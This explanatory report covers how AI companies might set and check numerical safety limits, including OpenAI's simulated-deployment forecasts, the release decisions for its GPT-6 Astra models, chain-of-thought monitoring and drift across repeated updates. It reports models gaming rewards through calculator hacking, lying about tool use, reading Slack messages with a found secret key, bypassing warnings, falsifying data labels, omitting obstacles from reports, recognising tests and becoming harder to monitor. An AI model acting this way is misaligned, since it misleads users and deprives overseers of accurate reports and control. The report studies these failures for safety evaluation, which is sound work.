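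Certification needs no correction for multiple tests if a system must pass a separate test for every behaviour. A behaviour that is over its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, so the chance of wrongly approving the whole system is also at most 5%. However, requiring more tests raises the chance of rejecting a good system. A company does need a correction if it tries several judges and reports the one that gives a pass. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate data.

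### Who has to prove what

Feng and colleagues presume that a system is over the limit until the data show otherwise, while the default in the monitoring tests is that it is within the limit. Suppose people label 1,000 responses and the limit is 3%. With 21 failures or fewer, the company can show that the system is under the limit, and with 39 or more, a critic can show that it is over. With about 22 to 38 failures, neither can prove their case, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

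More data narrows this range, but someone still has to choose the default and the acceptable error rates. If missing a breach is 20 times as bad as a needless rollback, a company should roll back whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The 5% in a significance test is a different quantity, the chance of an alarm when there is no breach. Converting one to the other requires an estimate of how often breaches occur. The limit and the relative severity of the two errors both depend on the harm involved.

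False alarms can also cause harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes CUSUM charts and similar tests for tracking how often clinicians disagree with a judge model. Some hospital judges block unsafe outputs or send urgent cases to a doctor, so switching one off after an alarm might remove a safeguard. The paper recommends that an alarm trigger a review proportionate to the risk, and that hospitals check their fallback before release.

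There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the company before release, because the company controls how much data it collects and a delay usually does limited harm. A regulator could keep the burden there after release by requiring the company to recertify the system every month. But a good system with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all 12 in a year only 7% of the time. To avoid this, the company would have to collect much more data, or the regulator would have to allow a retest, which would also give a bad system another chance to pass.

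## Forecasting failure rates from real conversations: OpenAI's simulated deployments

A failure rate on test questions is a poor guide to how often users will encounter the failure, because users ask different things. If a company picks questions that earlier models got wrong, the rate will be far higher than in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI got round this problem by replaying real ChatGPT conversations with a newer model and using its replies to forecast how often it would misbehave after release.

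### How the simulation works

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, strip out identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and the researchers add any that matter to their list.
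4. Judge models with fixed instructions look for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judges score real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose someone has asked GPT-5.2 four questions about a tax return. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 receives all four questions and GPT-5.2's first three answers, then writes the fourth answer.

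Real conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. Coding work may be harder to disguise. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6% of runs, against 0.76% in the original traffic (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)).

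Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involved deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The new forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

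### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate. If the observed rate was 10 per 100,000 turns (a turn is one reply from the model), a typical forecast would be between about 7 and 15.

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests for disallowed content, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across the three releases, 13 failure rates changed by at least 1.5 times. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7. Three of the five cases where the two methods disagreed concerned extremism. None of the models failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so that test couldn't register a change.

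However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 20, and the difficult prompts did so in 16.

A company could also simply assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, and it didn't. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The table shows eight of the categories, in cases per 100,000 turns:

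| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
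| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common behaviours dominate the average. The simulation predicted the tripling in lying about tools, which would have been a valuable warning, but it did worse than the no-change assumption on fabricated facts by about as much as it did better on lying about tools. The simulation would come out ahead overall if fabricated facts were excluded, and much further behind if lying about tools were excluded. One release with 20 categories is too little data to settle which method is better.

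The simulation came closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Some of that difference is inevitable, because an assumption of no change is already close when rates change little. A company might reasonably start from the previous model's rates and treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate.

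After seeing the results, the researchers also found two mistakes of their own. One had made the difficult prompts look worse at predicting rates than they were. With that mistake corrected, the simulation predicted rates better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, down from eight, and the researchers no longer treat that comparison as a confirmed prediction. The original forecasts are on a public registry, so readers can follow these changes.

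### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. Users who think the model has looked something up may trust its answer too much.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their audit found the behaviour, so the method would have exposed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was unusually common in GPT-5.1.

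For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop of about 85%, but the rate roughly tripled. Chance can't explain the gap, because the forecast came from about 200,000 conversations and corresponds to roughly three cases, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

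To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The users' messages and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated setting. This is a null test like the ones Kaplan ran, with real traffic as the comparison. Most of the gap remained. The researchers suspect the large errors arose mainly because they had generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live setting, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

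OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. This result is reassuring only if the repaired simulation can reproduce calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

Tools will remain hard to simulate even with the right software, because web pages and files change and OpenAI can't run an unreleased model on live systems that it could damage. For coding tasks, the researchers had another model make up the tools' responses. At first, a judge model comparing real and simulated runs side by side mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

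### A limit per 100,000 turns

With this method, a company can set a limit on how often a model fails in real use, forecast before release whether a new model will stay within it, and check afterwards whether it did. Suppose OpenAI had decided to accept at most 50 harassing replies per 100,000 turns. GPT-5.4 would have passed before release, with a forecast of 36.5, but exceeded the limit once deployed, with an observed rate of 63.4.

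A forecast therefore has to be well below the limit, and the results for GPT-5.4 give a rough idea of how far. The observed rate was more than twice the forecast in 5 of the 20 categories. Requiring forecasts to be below a quarter of the limit would have prevented every unexpected breach except those from calculator hacking. But the forecast for harassment would then have to be below 12.5, and a company applying this rule would reject many models that were actually within the limit. More accurate simulations would allow a smaller safety factor. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that simulated and real rates for the previous model typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

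Limits on relative change are easier to support, because OpenAI can simulate the old and new models in the same way and compare the results. An error that halves both estimated rates doesn't change the ratio between them. OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 50 to 70 cases per 100,000 turns. It judged that the absolute rate was still low and that the model "meets our safety bar in this area". OpenAI didn't give the bar as a number, so an outsider can't tell whether a rise to 100 would have failed to meet it.

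OpenAI also looked only for statistically significant changes. It used the 10% level and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so with 20 categories, about two would look significant by chance. A non-inferiority test on the same simulated replies would be a better way to check whether drift stays within a tolerance, but OpenAI would first have to choose a margin, meaning the largest increase in the failure rate it would accept.

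A limit per 100,000 turns also means little unless failures are always measured the same way. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment in 0.056% of turns, or 56 per 100,000. Two months later, the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000. Yet OpenAI didn't list harassment among the significant changes between the two models, so most of the apparent fall must have come from changes in measurement. Under a limit of 50, GPT-5.5 would have failed and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed easily, despite little change in behaviour.

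For the same reason, OpenAI said it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. A company that uses forecasts to justify a release could avoid this problem by keeping the old measurement running until it has checked the forecasts, even if it has already built a better measurement.

Companies also need to repeat the check they make after release. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt and in what people ask may account for some of this. A company that measured only the first two weeks could miss a breach that happened later without a change of model.

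Checking the forecasts after release doesn't reveal the judges' errors, because the same judges score the replies both times. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations led the judges to wrongly flag some replies as containing fabricated facts. Its rates for disallowed content measure the model alone, and the live product's additional safeguards should stop some disallowed replies from reaching users.

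### Rare failures

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. If a product handled a billion messages a day, a failure at this rate would happen 5,000 times a day. That might be tolerable for rude replies, but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon.

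The floor is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no new kinds and concluded that none occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and at least 10 times with 99.5% probability. They assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least 10 times, but they could not test this for unknown behaviours. With the roughly 200,000 conversations used for the GPT-5.4 forecast, the same reasoning could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 10 per 100,000.

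A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI therefore recommends deliberate attacks and other targeted tests for such risks. The old conversations may also lack anything that would trigger the failure, for instance if it depends on a tool users don't yet have.

### Missing users and long conversations

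The sample also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on the API can't assume these rates apply to its assistant. It could replay its own customers' conversations, but with 5,000 conversations a month it could only measure failures much more common than most of those in the table.

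Each simulation covers a single reply, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. If the new model is more flattering, its real conversations will gradually fill up with its own flattery, which may change what the user says next, and the simulation misses this. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but an effect limited to very long conversations might hardly change an average over all of them. The real rate of encouraging emotional reliance was three times the forecast. We would expect such an error if the behaviour builds up over time, but the simulated setting or a change in what users wrote could also have caused it.

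A rate per turn also doesn't show who is affected. If cases were evenly spread, a rate of 32 per 100,000 turns would mean about one case for someone who sent 3,000 messages. But replies that encourage emotional dependence are probably concentrated among people who already rely on the chatbot, some of whom may see dozens. For behaviours like this, a company could add a limit on the share of users who encounter the failure repeatedly, which would require scoring whole conversation histories after release.

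### Whether outsiders could check a stated limit

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

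Estimates based on WildChat differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two or three years old, but not accurate enough to enforce a limit. If a company promised at most 20 cases per 100,000 turns and the true rate was 10, an outsider with a typical error could report 4 or 24. But an estimate of 200 would be a good reason to demand an explanation.

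Outsiders also face practical obstacles. They would need the instructions the company gives its judges, and they would usually have to test the model through the API, where Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved quite differently from the version on the ChatGPT website. They also can't normally see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's judges read when they look for deception. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance. Some categories are also hard to define without it. For example, OpenAI counts a claim as fabricated only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim isn't true.

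WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, since all its conversations come from people using OpenAI's. Because the dataset is public, a developer could deliberately or accidentally train a model to behave well on those conversations.

Because OpenAI registered its forecast for GPT-5.4 publicly, anyone can see what it predicted and when, and the company can't quietly change the forecast to fit the result. But the result comes from private conversations, so outsiders can't check it. To verify compliance with a limit of 20 per 100,000, an independent auditor would need access to a random sample of real conversations, including the business traffic that OpenAI left out. The auditor would then have to run the registered judges on that sample and check some of their verdicts by hand.

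## GPT-6 Astra released, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld: a company's own standard

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had deployed widely. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it shipped the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, so a safety bar that stops a launch is progress. But it is hard to tell how high the bar is, or whether it was the same for all three models.

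### What improved in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran both models through simulations of 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, and an automated monitor graded any misaligned behaviour on a scale up to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

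The table combines these results with some of the card's other tests. The first five measures improved and the last two worsened.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Simulated coding tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by a reviewing model | 5% | 0% |
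| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, under the standard instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Showed signs of suspecting a test in the simulated coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Obeyed instructions about how to write its own reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Severe flags fell from 73 to 34, a 53% reduction that is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models were equally prone to severe flags, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 4,000 times. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, assuming the flags are independent.

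Neither model received a level 4 flag. By the rule of three, zero cases in 54,218 tasks is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 18,000. A company whose agents did a million such tasks a day couldn't rule out 55 cases a day. The monitor had raised level 4 flags only by mistake or on synthetic examples. If it caught only half of the real cases, the bound would rise to about 1 in 9,000.

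GPT-6 Astra did worse than Sol in at least one category, receiving more flags for searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys. It would therefore pass a relative limit on all severe behaviour but might fail one on credential searches. About one task in 1,600 led to a severe flag. In one of these, the model found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. OpenAI describes the overall prevalence as very low, but a customer with an absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 would have rejected both models.

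### A loss of monitoring affects the other results

A monitor can look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, called the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch summary, lists a decrease in "monitorability" among its seven main points. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less often contained evidence of what the model had done wrong. The model was also much better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, as the last row of the table shows for passages of about 1,000 tokens. OpenAI treats this ability as a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide things in it.

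Most of the loss occurred because GPT-6 Astra wrote less. When it reasoned at greater length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in a few tests. Monitors given only the model's actions did better with GPT-6 Astra than with Sol, while monitors given everything generally did worse.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra because it considers good alignment the main protection and monitoring a second layer. It also extended monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

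The trade may well be a good one, but the evidence that severe misbehaviour halved comes from the monitor's flags, so a drop in the monitor's ability could explain part of the apparent fall. Suppose the monitor never flags an innocent action and catches 90% of Sol's severe ones. The 73 flags then imply about 81 severe actions, of which 8 escaped notice. If it catches 80% of GPT-6 Astra's, the 34 flags imply about 42 severe actions, so the newer model would misbehave about half as often but the same number, 8, would escape notice. If the monitor caught only 42% of GPT-6 Astra's severe actions, the two models would have misbehaved equally often.

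A drop that large seems unlikely for destructive actions, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can usually recognise them without reading the model's reasoning. It is harder to rule out for subtler failures, such as deliberately poor work, where the model's actions may look the same as an honest mistake.

A company could combine both measures by limiting the number of severe actions that its monitor misses. It would have to estimate the share that the monitor catches, and it can do that only with misbehaviour it already knows about. OpenAI estimates this share partly by instructing the model to misbehave, but instructed misbehaviour may not resemble misbehaviour that the model starts on its own.

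### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get a misleadingly high score. OpenAI compares a test in which a model reasons about how it will be graded to an exam whose questions it has already seen.

Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo said that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour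 were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

The test awareness that GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning can't explain much of the improvement. If the model had recognised half of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, its rate of falsification in the rest would have been 0.34%, still far below 36%. But the model could also have recognised tests without saying so in its reasoning. If it had recognised 99% of them this way and behaved perfectly in those, its rate in the rest would have been 17%. Nobody knows how often the model silently recognises tests, and this becomes harder to estimate as its reasoning becomes less informative.

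OpenAI tried to check for this problem in its coding simulation. When it excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, the reduction in severe flags was 57%, slightly larger than before. In side-by-side comparisons, Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-6 Astra might still notice differences that Sol misses.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly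 identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, these figures overstate the real danger. AISI was still investigating this, and noted that before real security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated.

A tolerance could include a rule about when a test counts. For example, a company might disregard a reassuring result if the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 10% of runs. OpenAI's coding simulation, at 9.6%, would just qualify, while Apollo's tests wouldn't. But a model could satisfy this rule by leaving its suspicions out of its reasoning.

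### A limit on lost monitoring, without a number

OpenAI's system card says the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The passage doesn't give a number for the limit or name a metric. OpenAI promised to share more about its approach in the coming months.

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing" and that it would hold back further scaling "as needed" (Pachocki, 2026). He expected progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. His essay doesn't give a numerical threshold either.

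Choosing a limit for monitorability would be difficult. OpenAI's score combines the share of relevant cases that a monitor detects with the share of other cases that it correctly clears, and it usually rises with the length of the reasoning. At the medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra writes much less than Sol, so it looks considerably worse there than in a comparison at equal length. A limit would have to specify whether to compare models at the same setting or at equal length. The same setting seems better, since it reflects the reasoning a monitor will have to work with when customers use the model.

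The score can also improve for bad reasons. In one test, GPT-6 Astra's actions became easier to monitor because the model was worse at hiding a forbidden act. OpenAI concluded that the model's intent to hide the act had not decreased.

Some researchers thought the loss was already too great. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the model could solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head" and found this extremely concerning. Reports had also said the model used a new architecture, the looped Transformer, which can run text through the same layers several times and so do more computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) found that several experts were less worried about this model than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI said it was quite confident that architecture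 wasn't why the model had gained more control over its reasoning, but it hadn't found the cause.

Pachocki wrote at the time that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the dispute had helped write a 2025 paper, which had about forty authors and called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. They broadly agreed that it was worth protecting but had not settled how much of it a developer could give up in return for a better-behaved model.

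### What fell short in GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), one evaluated whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other how it reported its actions. OpenAI did not publish the tests, the scores or the standard for release with its decision.

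The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests on both subjects. So does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same series. Jain may have meant some of these tests, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. An outsider who knew the tests would still need the scores to judge how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was.

Jain's comparison with the predecessor suggests a relative limit, so the choice of reference model matters a great deal. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra had bypassed 30% of warnings. That would be clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra's 19% but less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 64%. OpenAI would then have withheld a model that bypassed a smaller share of warnings than one it had released that summer. This could still be reasonable, because OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to do more complex tasks with less human help, so each failure might have done more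 damage.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra reveals about the bar

Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had also become worse in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main findings of its system card. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was harder to monitor through its reasoning. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to jailbreak and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses.

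| Model | Known to be worse than its predecessor at | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | producing reasoning that a monitor can use | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | staying within its authorised scope, reporting its actions | Withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | reporting known obstacles, resisting jailbreaks, producing reasoning that a monitor can use (in some tests) | Released after changes to its refusals |

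OpenAI evidently allows a new model to do worse than its predecessor on some measures. A rule against any decline would block nearly every release, because with so many measures, at least one is likely to fall by chance. So the company must be either weighing gains against losses or applying a separate margin to each test.

The table lists honest reporting for both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, but OpenAI withheld only GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2's decline may have been smaller, OpenAI may consider failing to report an obstacle less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 did, or GPT-6.1 may have failed mainly on scope. It is equally possible that OpenAI lowered its standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", but readers would need the corresponding result for GPT-6.1 to tell these explanations apart.

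The commitment on monitoring has the same problem. In September, OpenAI said it would accept no further loss beyond a limit. By November it had accepted a further loss in some tests, which may have been well within the limit. Because the limit has no public number, nobody outside the company can check whether OpenAI has exceeded it, and OpenAI can't prove that it hasn't.

Mowshowitz argues that even steady scores are bad news, because results become more misleading as models recognise tests more often, and because more capable models need to meet a higher standard. The first reason is persuasive, given Apollo's findings. The second depends on how the model is used. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement under its own framework, and a failure rate that was tolerable in a coding assistant may be too high in a system that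 helps build its successors.

### Whether a company should set its own bar

OpenAI does publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy for handling them, describes in words what a model must be able to do to count as "High" or "Critical". A model is Critical for cybersecurity, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. But a capability threshold only determines when stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions that the company also strengthened its alignment "thresholds" after its agents broke into another company's systems in July, but it doesn't state what those thresholds are.

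There are good reasons to let the developer make these decisions. It can read the model's full reasoning, test the model long before outsiders get access, and replace a test quickly. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests within three weeks of GPT-6 Astra's launch. It had already dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored too well on them to be told apart. A threshold written into law could soon refer to a test that nobody uses. Developers might also train their models to pass any test whose details were public.

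The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also supports this side. OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month, which it would be unlikely to do if its standard had no influence on its decisions. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the July break-in and held back certain larger training runs until late August. Even Mowshowitz, who considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", credited OpenAI for plainly admitting that GPT-6.2 had reached the self-improvement threshold and that its resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

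The main objection to letting a company set its own standard concerns incentives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people with the final say are therefore also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. One cancelled launch shows that they will sometimes stop a release, but not how bad a model has to be before they do, or how often they have let a borderline model through.

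Pachocki wrote that commitments such as the Preparedness Framework need to become "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, since other companies might go further than OpenAI.

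In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said the company was still writing a framework for this. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the protections OpenAI applies from training to deployment and said stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It also proposed rules requiring every leading developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits, partly because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that the proposal leaves open the threshold and how to pass it.

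A shared standard would reduce the pressure on each company, but it wouldn't necessarily be strict. OpenAI has said it will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, and companies that write a standard together all have an interest in one their current models can pass. Governments have begun to require developers to explain their risk criteria, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework for the rules in California and the European Union.

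OpenAI could already make its own standard easier to check. It publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before releasing the model, and it could register its pass marks in a similar way. Before the final tests, it would give an independent auditor the test questions, the scoring rules and the largest decline it would accept on each measure. After the decision, it would publish the scores and say which limits the model had missed. The questions could stay secret so that nobody could train on them. For GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, such a record would have shown whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard of honest reporting.

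## Small changes that add up: repeated updates and long-running agents

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra partly by comparing it with its predecessor. If a company does this for every release and allows each one a failure rate up to 2 percentage points higher than the last, twelve updates can raise the rate by 24 points without breaching the threshold. Comparing every update with the same fixed reference would limit the total increase to 2 points.

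Those are worst cases, and a good test will stop some of the decline. Suppose every proposed update is truly 1 point worse than the version in use, and the measured difference has a standard error of half a point. A non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin that compares each update with the last version accepts about 52% of them, so twelve proposals would lead to a total decline of about 6 points. If the test uses a fixed reference instead, each update has the same 52% chance of passing until one does. The next update would then be 2 points worse than the reference and have a 2.5% chance of passing.

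Drug researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. A developer kept proposing new versions, and an automatic rule with a 5-point margin accepted or rejected them. In one simulation the proposals got steadily worse for 200 rounds. In another they improved at first, then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the final sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects.

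| Rule for accepting an update | Proposals steadily worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last accepted version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every accepted version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last version lost 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing with the first version prevented that loss, but in the second simulation the first version was so easy to match that the rule allowed later gains to be lost. Comparing with every accepted version did well in both simulations, but it is slower to accept good updates. When large improvements were available in every round, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run with this rule, compared with 77.1% when comparing only with the last version.

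That rule also requires every old version to remain available, which a company renting its model can't count on. Its guarantee against bad approvals assumes stable conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees no longer hold when the data change over time, as they would if a chatbot's users changed.

### Cumulative allowances and full re-approval

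A cumulative allowance caps the total worsening since the last full approval, say at 3 points, in addition to any cap on each update. If improvements restore the allowance, this is equivalent to a fixed reference with a 3-point margin, because the changes between neighbouring versions add up to the difference between the first and the last. The company only ever needs to run two neighbouring versions side by side, but the noise in each comparison accumulates. If each comparison uses fresh answers and has a standard error of half a point, the total over twelve updates has a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% interval of about 3.4 points either way, which is more than the allowance.

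A stricter company might refuse to let improvements restore the allowance. But random error makes some updates look worse even when nothing has changed. With the same standard error, this would use up an average of 0.2 points per update, so twelve harmless updates would use up 2.4 of the 3 points. Counting only statistically clear declines would avoid this, but would also miss the small declines that the allowance is supposed to catch.

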